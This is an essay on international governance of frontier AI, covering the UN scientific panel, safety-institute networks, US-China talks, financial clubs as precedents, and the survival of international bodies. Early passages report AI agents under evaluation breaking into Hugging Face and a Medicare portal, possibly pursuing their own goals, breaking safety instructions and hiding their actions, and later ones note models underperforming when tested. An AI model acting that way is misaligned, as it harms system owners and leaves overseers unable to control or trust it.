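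The Panel moved quickly because it did not need government approval. It first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July. It warned that governments face an "evidence dilemma", since by the time they have good evidence about a risk it may be too late to act (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It also found that government experts mainly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share". The members said they broadly agreed with the text, though none had to endorse every point.

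In September the Panel published a brief on the agents that OpenAI was evaluating when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two explanations. The simpler one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The Panel found no assurance that people could reliably control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

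Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and that the Panel's own workings are opaque. The first objection is partly unfair, because the Panel's passages in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* list ordinary failures in network isolation, passwords and monitoring. But experts who avoid recommending a policy can still favour one by choosing which cause to stress. If the main cause was how companies train agents, governments might fund research or restrict training, whereas if it was negligence, they might just make OpenAI pay.

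The Panel also had to rely on evidence that originated with OpenAI. The company engaged two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR said it would answer specific questions and not investigate every cause, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The Panel's mandate is to assess existing research, so it had no power to demand the rest of the records.

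### The network of AI safety institutes

National AI safety institutes can test models themselves. In May 2024 governments agreed in Seoul to link them in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

Governments soon began to drop the word "safety". Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They now concentrate on measuring AI systems, while each government decides which risks to tolerate. That narrower purpose probably made it easier for the Trump administration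 to stay in the network.

In 2024 the network ran its first joint test, on an open-weight model made by Meta. In a second exercise, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards varied between languages and that automated graders were not always reliable. A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. The members learned more about testing than about any particular danger, because small differences in settings or translation could change a model's score. This groundwork is useful because two governments can't compare results until they measure the same thing. The exercises also gave junior members a real role, since an American laboratory would struggle to test Kiswahili safeguards without Kiswahili speakers. But anybody can download an open-weight model, so the first two exercises did not show whether a developer would give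 ten governments access to an unreleased one.

Before the network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo) proposed three grades of membership.

| Grade | Who would qualify | Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Core member | Countries with an AI safety institute or an equivalent | Votes, leadership of working groups and all shared resources |
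| Associate member | Countries whose work on AI safety is at an early stage | Places in working groups, some resources, and attendance at decisions without a vote |
| Observer | Other governments, international organisations, universities and companies | Places in particular working groups |

The countries with the most developed institutes, probably the United States and Britain, would have permanent places in the secretariat, and one to three other core members would join them in rotation. As under the Antarctic Treaty, a junior member could earn a vote by doing the work. But Adan and colleagues would also use the lower grades of membership for capable countries that the core members distrust. They suggest admitting some Chinese researchers and universities in this way, which means China could build an excellent institute and still have no vote.

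Votes might matter less than access to information, because the network has no authority over companies. Adan and colleagues think members should share some test results, but warn that companies may refuse voluntary testing if they expect many governments to see the results, and that governments may not want to reveal what a model can do in a cyberattack. They suggest sharing the most sensitive methods only among members that already exchange intelligence. Kenya could then be a full core member and still know much less than Britain about the models most likely to harm Kenya.

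### Whether shared facts bring cooperation

When the Panel published its July report, Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News (2026)). Pouget and colleagues write, more cautiously, that shared scientific understanding does not guarantee cooperation but has been a necessary precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation.

Other cases suggest that states can reach agreements without settled science or a shared technical body. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 while scientists were still debating what had caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972 without a common technical body because each could trust its own satellites to count the other's launchers. Weaker states had no such satellites. A technical body is therefore worth more to them than to the leading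 powers, which is one reason the leading powers may do little to protect it.

Events in autumn 2026 also count against the hopeful view. The Panel published its brief on 21 September, and Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days later. At the Council that month, the United States rejected global governance of AI while China called for limits and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Both governments had the same findings, but they disagreed about who would gain from common rules, and more evidence about agents would not have settled that.

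In November a UN committee approved a Russian draft about supporting the Panel and its companion forum, the Global Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that it passed by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). Western governments mainly objected to the passages on sharing technology and preventing monopolies, not to the scientists. But an expert body needs some protection from such disputes, and the Panel had become the subject of one within ten months of its appointment.

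The best evidence to the contrary is a declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must remain under human control. They called for governments to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. But they adopted the declaration the day the brief came out, so they had presumably negotiated most of it beforehand. The break-in probably influenced them more than the Panel's account of it.

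Facts seem to help most when states already want the same result but don't know how to get it. Two governments that both want early warning of rogue agents can use a common definition of an incident. If they disagree about who should control AI, a shared report may give each of them new arguments. The Panel found, for example, that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Washington could cite that figure as a reason to protect its lead, while Brazil could cite it as evidence of a monopoly that should be broken up.

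### What outsiders can see, and what a limit would require

A technical body can learn a fair amount without permission from developers or their governments. Its experts can read published research, test open-weight models and question public chatbots. They can look for new data centres in satellite images and interview the victims of an incident. But without permission they can't examine an unreleased model, or one that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI did with the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. They also can't see what a model does with its safeguards switched off, or read the logs that would show what an agent was trying to do. A leading power can withdraw access that a company has given. The American order of June 2026 covered all foreign nationals, and a permanent order of that kind would shut out foreign testers too.

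Access to a finished model is not enough to verify a limit on training. The Panel warns that models can sometimes detect when they are being tested and may respond by performing below their ability. Even a perfect test would not show how much computation went into training a model, or whether its developer had trained another one elsewhere.

Inspectors would have to count chips and measure how long they run, much as the IAEA counts plutonium. The table shows how long a developer would need to reach two possible limits, the 10<sup>24</sup> operations in MIRI's draft treaty and the 10<sup>26</sup> that Schwab and colleagues use to define a frontier model. It assumes that an advanced chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100.

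| Chips in use | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

A monthly visit might catch a breach of the higher limit in time, but a large data centre could exceed the lower one overnight. Inspectors would therefore need continuous monitoring, from devices on the site or from the chips themselves. They would also need a complete list of large data centres, which they could check against chip makers' sales records and electricity use. Inspectors could find out what the chips had been doing by asking the developer to save copies of a model during training, then rerunning a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and comparing the results. Developers would want guarantees that none of this exposed their secrets. The treaty would also have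 to say what happens if a government turns inspectors away, because otherwise a guilty state would refuse them entry.

The nuclear precedent is least helpful in deciding whom to inspect. The IAEA mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons, not the arsenals of the strongest states. Inspectors of AI training would have to focus on the strongest, since the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest clusters. Leading powers have opened their most sensitive sites before. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases, but neither government let a body of weaker states carry out the inspections.

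## Two-power channels, clubs and universal forums

The 1987 missile treaty had only two parties, although many other states lay within range of the missiles. An agreement on AI could also be limited to two states, start with a group of willing governments, or be open to every state. In 2026 governments tried all three approaches at once.

### Three breadths of membership

A two-power channel includes only the leading powers, the United States and China. A club begins with a limited number of states that agree on a standard, and may admit others later. A universal forum is open to every state. The case for each depends on premises that may be false.

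| Breadth | Why it might work | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Two-power channel | The two states that control most of the risk can settle matters quickly | They trust each other enough to exchange useful information, and what they agree also protects other countries |
| Club that widens | A few willing members can write a demanding standard, which outsiders then adopt | The members control something that outsiders need, and the standard suits states that had no part in writing it |
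| Universal forum | Every state has had a say, so more of them accept the result, and none becomes a refuge for unsafe developers | Governments that disagree can still adopt something useful, and the leading powers comply with it |

Bargaining is simpler with fewer members. Two governments have one relationship between them, twenty have 190, and the 193 members of the United Nations have 18,528. Most states negotiate in groups, which reduces the number a good deal, but an agreement in a universal forum still has to satisfy governments that want very different things.

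The membership rule also seems to affect what a body works on. Guey and colleagues coded fifteen AI bodies and documents by how they admit members and what they emphasise. Those that require shared values, such as the G7's AI process, concentrated on safety and rights, while those open to all gave more weight to development and national sovereignty. The sample is small, and the coding relies more on founding texts than on conduct. But one would expect this pattern, because most states have no frontier developer to restrain and would like more computing power. A body that any state can join will probably spend much of its time on access to AI.

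### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In September their governments agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The Shenzhen meeting added an understanding about weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that people should take part in any military decision an AI system makes, and that such systems should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi called more generally for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

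Bessent's version goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither account of the Shenzhen meeting defines a major military action or mentions a way to check compliance. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough and attributes the promise of closer cooperation on AI to the Chinese summary of the talks.

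The two powers have not moved especially fast. They agreed on a channel for warnings more than two years after their officials first held formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. They also struggle to keep AI separate from their other disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The trade truce between the countries expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

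An incident channel works only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his US counterpart. Suspicion would probably be as strong after an AI incident, since a government whose systems had been attacked might suspect that someone had ordered the attack. The US government also can't report incidents it doesn't know about, and American companies have no general duty to tell it about them. If one of their AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry, US officials might learn of it as late as Australia learned about the Medicare portal.

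Junior members get no rights from a channel between two other states. If an American AI agent damaged a hospital network in Kenya, a US-China channel would not oblige either government to warn Kenya. Kenya would still benefit if the channel kept a misunderstanding from growing into a war.

Promises between two powers sometimes spread. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their own companies. Two months later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted the same rule. The promise's effect on China's behaviour is less clear. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that Chinese groups were breaking into fewer American companies, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By late 2018 US officials were accusing China of violating the agreement.

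### Bank rules written by a few states

In June 1974 West German regulators closed Herstatt, a bank that had lost heavily on currency trading. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day and never received the dollars it owed them. Within months the central banks of the main industrial countries set up a committee of bank supervisors in Basel, Switzerland, with twelve member countries. The Basel Committee works by consensus and has no legal power.

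In 1988 the Basel Committee agreed that international banks should have capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A loan of 100 to a company counted in full and required 8 of capital, whereas a mortgage of 100 counted as 50 and required 4.

This standard grew out of a deal between two powers. After the committee's talks stalled, American and British regulators published a joint proposal in January 1987 that they might also apply to foreign banks. This put pressure on the other members because New York and London were the world's main financial centres. Japan soon reached an agreement with the two countries, and the other members preferred to settle the matter in the committee. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted the 1988 standard. Most had no say in it, but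 they adopted it because their banks wanted to do business in the members' markets and investors treated the 8 per cent as a sign of a sound bank.

Thailand's experience shows what a state may lose by having no seat on the committee that sets the rules. Under the Basel Committee's 1988 standard, a bank that lent 100 to a Thai bank needed capital of 8 if the loan ran for more than a year, but only 1.6 if it was shorter. This made short loans cheaper to make. Critics blame the rule for some of the short-term debt that made the Asian financial crisis of 1997 so severe when foreign lenders suddenly demanded repayment. Thailand had other problems, including a fixed exchange rate, but a Thai member of the committee would have had good reason to object to the rule. The committee admitted China, India and Brazil only in 2009, after a crisis that had started in its existing members' banks.

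The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering, put more direct pressure on outsiders. The G7 created it in 1989 with sixteen members, which wrote forty recommendations within a year. In June 2000 the FATF listed fifteen non-member countries and territories as uncooperative, including Russia, Israel and the Philippines. Russia passed a law against money laundering in 2001, got off the list in 2002 and joined the task force in 2003. More than 200 jurisdictions have now promised to follow the FATF's standards. In a 2021 study for the IMF, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when the FATF puts a country on its list for increased monitoring.

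The FATF has been better at changing laws than conduct. In 2022 it reported that 76 per cent of countries had adequate rules, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many applied them much less effectively. It has also had little power over its strongest member. In March 2025 the US Treasury stopped enforcing a law that required American companies to name their real owners, although Congress had passed the law partly to meet the FATF's standard.

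Both clubs succeeded because their members controlled access to finance that nearly every country needed. An AI club that included the United States could use access to models and chips in a similar way. Without the United States, a club would have to rely mostly on access to its members' markets. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, has argued that companies should have to accept certain safety principles before selling in a market.

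The size of its members' market limits what such a club can demand. Suppose an American developer gets 20 per cent of its revenue from the club's members. It would probably file prompt incident reports if they cost 2 per cent of its revenue. But if the club demanded a worldwide delay in releasing a model, and the delay cost 25 per cent, the developer would do better to leave those markets. Clubs can also be slow to admit new members. China joined the FATF eighteen years after it was founded and the Basel Committee after thirty-five. An AI club that took as long to admit China might have little effect on the systems that worried its founders.

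### Cyber talks at the United Nations

In 1998 Russia first asked the United Nations to discuss the security of computer networks. For two decades small groups of government experts did most of the work. These groups always included experts from the five permanent members of the Security Council and decided by consensus. In July 2015 a group from twenty countries agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack its computer emergency teams, and should help a state under attack if it asks. The General Assembly endorsed the norms without a vote.

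That December, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia denied responsibility. If the charges are right, a government whose expert had agreed to the norms ignored an important one within months.

A larger expert group failed to agree on a report in 2017. The United States wanted the report to confirm that existing law allowed states to defend themselves and take countermeasures against cyberattacks. Cuba's expert replied that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations, and Russia and China also had reservations. The next year the General Assembly passed two competing resolutions. The American resolution continued the expert group, with 25 members, while the Russian one created a working group open to every state. Many governments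 voted for both.

The split did less damage than it might have. In 2021 both groups adopted consensus reports that repeated the eleven norms. The working group's successor launched a directory of officials whom governments can contact during a cyber incident, and in 2025 its members agreed to replace it with a permanent forum. Small states that had never sat among the experts could now speak and use the directory. But neither track produced a binding rule or a way to check compliance, and the legal dispute of 2017 remains largely unsettled.

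A universal forum on AI could probably agree on measures similar to those from the cyber talks, such as a list of contacts and a common definition of an incident. Twenty countries drafted the cyber norms, so a club may still have to draft the norms for AI. The cyber talks give much less reason to expect that a universal forum could restrain a leading power in a field with military uses.

### Where governments discuss AI

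By the end of 2026, a government that cared about AI safety had several forums to choose from, but none could stop a company from releasing a model.

| Forum | Members | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Anything both accept |
| AI summits | Governments the host invites | Whether to sign a declaration |
| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | The wording of joint statements |
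| UN Global Dialogue | All UN member states | Nothing binding, although its co-chairs summarise the discussion |
| WAICO | 29 founding states | Reports of the founding agreement give no voting rules |

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The United States and China both signed the declaration there, and Computer Weekly lists Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya among the other signatories. Ministers at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were more specific, agreeing that AI could pose severe risks by helping terrorists obtain chemical or biological weapons. The United States signed their statement but China did not, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China signed the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States did not.

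Britain also refused to sign in Paris. A government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address national security well enough (HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*). The fourth summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. The series has let junior members meet the leading powers regularly, but each host chooses the guests and the theme, and governments can decline to sign a declaration.

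The UN Global Dialogue is open to every member state. After months of consultations, it met for two days in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September, and the next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation, in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), argues that the inclusiveness that makes the forum legitimate also makes agreement harder. Participants in the first session widely shared a concern about harm to children, which governments can agree on without settling who controls frontier AI. The Dialogue also reached states that the summits missed. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined an AI debate before, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

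Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement of China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and ten African states. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation committed to "extensive consultation and joint contribution". The article does not say who pays, how members vote or when the agreement takes effect. If China provides the headquarters and most of the money, it may not need extra votes to run the organisation.

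WAICO is universal in principle. Guterres attended the launch and said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Most rich democracies have not yet joined. Joining may still make sense for a poor country because of the promised help with AI development. Membership would do less for the country's safety unless Chinese developers also had to report incidents or submit to tests.

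The G20's leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Washington wants members to create no new institutions for AI, while Canada wants more attention to safety and public trust. As host, the United States has cut the G20's working groups from sixteen to four tracks and put AI under innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026). It did not invite South Africa, a G20 member, because of a political dispute (Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026)). South Africa had asked for stronger oversight of frontier AI in September. The host of an informal club has a good deal of control over the agenda, and a junior member's place can depend on its relations with the host. Britain, which takes over the presidency in 2027, plans to make AI a priority.

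Keeping up with all these forums is hard for small governments. In 2026 a minister from a small state might have gone to New Delhi in February, Geneva and Shanghai in July, New York in September and Barbados in November. A leading power can staff every meeting and take each issue to the forum where it expects the best result.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

On 21 September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement on human control of AI. Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed it, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to share reports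 of serious incidents and to make testing expertise available in every region. They also call on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reach certain capabilities.

The signatories include the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Kazakhstan, so they are not a club of democracies. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, reasoned that AI risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation (CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*). That reasoning would apply to most of the signatories.

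The United States, China, Britain, France and India did not sign the declaration. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested that some of the absent governments might prefer to launch a text of their own, and France launched one seven weeks later. Britain's prime minister preferred to work on safety standards during his country's G20 presidency.

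Støre and Stubb chose not to ask for a slowdown in AI development. Stubb personally wanted a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left its form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the United Nations (InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026)). Leaving the form open made the statement easier to sign but harder to put into practice, because it does not specify who would run the institution or what would happen to a state that ignored it.

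Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a somewhat different body, a global organisation for "technology stability" that would help to set rules and limits, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*. Carney used to chair the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries and a few others, so he may have been thinking of a club of regulators more than of UN inspectors. Such a club could start sooner, but most African states would have no seat at first, as they had none on the Basel Committee.

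France's text is the Paris Call of 9 November. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) says the signatories want advanced AI to be "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Under the Call, developers promise to disclose known risks, plan ways to interrupt their models, and test for misuse and loss of control. Non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral among the participating companies, and notes that the announcement included no timetable or penalties. Macron later counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders as signatories.

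The directory might help junior members sooner than a new UN institution would, since they could use it without building an institute or joining an organisation. But the companies would supply evidence about themselves, and the public list would presumably omit the results most relevant to an attack. Finland supports both this text and the September statement, so governments need not choose between them.

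OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has favoured a club led by the United States. In a July 2024 *Washington Post* article, he called for a coalition of like-minded countries that would develop AI together and stay ahead of authoritarian states. One version would link national AI safety institutes and set up a fund to help countries that accepted the coalition's rules build computing capacity. At the United Nations in September 2026, he put more stress on cooperation between rivals and said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

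Junior members of an American coalition would gain resources and probably early information, but they would depend more heavily on the United States and suffer more from another cut-off like the one in June 2026. A coalition designed to stay ahead of China would also struggle to persuade China to accept the same limits.

Guterres chose the universal route. On 23 November he and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, closed a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown by calling on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He wanted comparable tests, shared terms and lessons from serious incidents, rather than identical national rules, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The closing statement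 was a political appeal by the hosts, with no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to build support for the framework.

Bridgetown focused more than the other initiatives on what poor countries lack. A UN official said that high-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to incidents, while low-income countries have six (Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*). A government can do little with a warning from a leading power if it has nobody to act on it. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI skills and infrastructure, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the closing statement named no donors.

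Mottley also asked that an AI company pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government be able to switch off any AI system it has bought. Barbados could require the switch in its contracts. A supplier might refuse such a small customer, but several Caribbean states buying together would have a better chance. The switch would only work on systems Barbados had bought. To stop an agent attacking from abroad, Barbados would need help from the state where the agent's company is based.

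The United States rejects most of these plans. Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country would refuse any globalist scheme to control AI. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that rapid progress was no reason to constrain AI with new structures of global governance. The position has some logic, since a slow international body might enforce outdated rules and rivals could use it to hold back American companies. The position also allows cooperation that Washington can control, such as the dialogue with Beijing and joint testing with other institutes.

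| Proposal | Who backs it | What junior members would get |
|---|---|---|
| September statement | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Incident reports, access to testing, and perhaps a place in a new institution |
| Paris Call | 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders | A public directory of test results |
| US-led coalition | Sam Altman | Computing power and a part in testing, if they accept the coalition's rules |
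| Framework within a year | Guterres and Mottley | Comparable tests and shared lessons, and money if donors appear |
| No new global bodies | The US government | Whatever Washington offers them separately |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Security Council that governments begin with a narrow agreement that all its members could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. The permanent members have already renounced such weapons, so none would openly give up a right by accepting the ban, but it would also demand little of them unless it obliged their companies to test models for this danger and block such uses.

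### Whether it takes a disaster

Most of the governments that want global rules use frontier AI but do not build it, and their declarations have not brought in the United States or China. Some people conclude that only a catastrophe will break the deadlock. They think both countries know the risks but expect to gain more from freedom than from restraint, and that a disaster would change how much they value restraint.

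There are good precedents for governments agreeing on international rules soon after a crisis. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. By late September, governments including the Soviet Union's had adopted a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) extended its standards to the financing of terrorism within seven weeks.

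In both cases, however, much of the work had already been done. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents the year before Chernobyl, and the FATF already had members, staff and a method of reviewing countries. Covid-19 was a far larger disaster, but governments took two years to begin negotiating a pandemic agreement and adopted one only in May 2025, after the United States had announced that it would leave the World Health Organization. A crisis can speed up an agreement that already exists in outline, but it does not reliably lead governments to create a new one.

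Smaller incidents have already had some effect. The September statement cites AI systems that got around safeguards and broke into real networks, and the US–China incident channel followed within days. Neither the statement nor the channel created binding rules. A worse incident might lead to such rules, but it might also lead each power to blame the other and tighten control over its own models, as Washington did in June.

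The institution proposed in the September statement would convene states when AI systems crossed agreed capability thresholds, so a test result could trigger a meeting before a disaster. The statement does not specify those thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Governments could start to define them without the United States or China, but they would need access to American and Chinese models to know when a model had crossed one.

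## How long such bodies last when power shifts

The founders of an AI body will write its rules to suit the states that lead in AI today, which may not lead for long. When power shifts, members can rewrite the rules, stop using the body, leave it or close it.

### Survival without cooperation

An international body can turn out in four main ways, and some bodies go through several of them.

| Outcome | What an observer would see | Example |
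|---|---|---|
| It works | Members act differently because of it | The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) in its early years, when it divided American aid among European states |
| It survives without much activity | An office and perhaps some meetings, but little else | The Arab Maghreb Union, whose members did not all meet between 1994 and 2012 |
| Members leave | Fewer members and usually less money | UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, after the United States left in 1984 |
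| It closes, or another body replaces it | Its work ends or moves elsewhere | The OEEC in 1961, when it became the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) |

A body's survival is little evidence that it is useful, because members can keep an office and hold a yearly meeting at little cost. Members must also agree to close a body, so they often leave a useless one in place. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) suggests that governments track a body's meetings and output separately and compare both with its past record. But an AI council could do well on both measures without affecting any AI model.

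An idle body can still be worth keeping. By the late 1950s, American aid had wound down and the OEEC's members had failed to agree on a free trade area, but they kept meeting. They used those meetings to negotiate the OEEC's conversion into the OECD, which took on new work such as country reviews and development aid.

### Which organisations die

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist, after an average of 23 years. Scholars used to assume that such organisations hardly ever die. The work often continued, since 61 had successors and 40 merged with other organisations. Members formally dissolved 58, and 48 gradually stopped operating.

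She then estimated how an organisation's features changed its risk of dying at any given time. Each additional member was associated with a risk about 3 per cent lower, though size may be partly a result of success, since successful organisations attract members. When she counted an organisation whose work continued elsewhere as a survivor, security organisations were about 80 per cent more likely to die than economic ones, and technical organisations about half as likely. If AI bodies follow that pattern, a network for testing AI models would probably outlast a treaty that limited them.

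Her later study, *What Kills International Organizations?* (2021), finds that outside shocks are a leading cause of such organisations ending. Of the 47 that existed when the First World War began, 16 ended during the war or in the decade after it. Those that lasted had, on average, twice as many members at the start of the war as those that ended.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out voting rules because they are hard to compare across two centuries. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, included them in a similar analysis of 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014. Of these, 36 died, 16 gave way to new organisations and 9 became part of existing ones. Staff size made the clearest difference. In their main estimate for the years since 1945, organisations with more than fifty staff had about a tenth of the risk of dying that smaller ones had. Officials may save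 an organisation by brokering compromises, finding it new tasks or lobbying for money. But the estimate may exaggerate the effect, because staff records were missing mostly for failed organisations, and Debre and Dijkstra classed some of these as small when they found no sign of a large staff.

Organisations that could decide by majority were more likely to die in their first years than those that needed consensus, but less likely to die after about a decade. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that voting coalitions take time to settle. Governments that cannot accept being outvoted may also close such bodies early, leaving those whose members mostly agree. Unequal power among members had no significant effect on survival, and neither did clauses on exit or amendment. With only 36 deaths in the data, however, a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

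Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, asked how many surviving organisations were still doing anything. She studied seventy economic organisations from 1948 to 2013 that aimed at free trade among their members. She used the size of the members' economies, the distance between them and a few other facts to predict how much they would trade. If an organisation still operated but its members traded less than predicted, she called it a zombie. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

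Trade is a rough measure of a regional body's success. The Economic Community of West African States did little to increase trade, but it turned to security in 1990 and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping force.

Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if they could attract good staff and let them act independently. The Caribbean Community placed its headquarters in Georgetown when Guyana was fairly prosperous, and later struggled to fill senior posts as the city became poorer and more violent. An AI body would have to recruit from companies that pay far more than governments do.

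States also leave organisations that carry on without them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, count 488 exits since 1914. They find that states often leave to demand changes, at some harm to themselves, and that exits are often temporary. In an earlier article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), they doubt that withdrawals generally kill organisations. A conference version of that article, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, finds that organisations are more likely to die when a larger share of their members leaves. Organisations tended to survive the exit of a region's strongest state, and many of those states came back, often after reforms.

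This is only mildly reassuring for AI. A trade organisation that loses its largest member can still promote trade among the rest, but if the United States left a body that limited frontier training, the body would no longer cover much of the training it was supposed to limit.

### What goes with good performance

The political scientist Ranjit Lall compared the performance of 53 international bodies, using evaluations by donor governments and a survey of staff. Bodies performed better if their officials were independent of governments in practice, but formal independence was a poor predictor of this. Officials gained practical independence by doing technical work that governments found hard to supervise and by forming alliances with groups outside government. Forethought reports another survey, in which staff thought their organisations solved problems less well if members decided by consensus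 and better if the secretariat was autonomous, though staff have an obvious interest in favouring autonomy.

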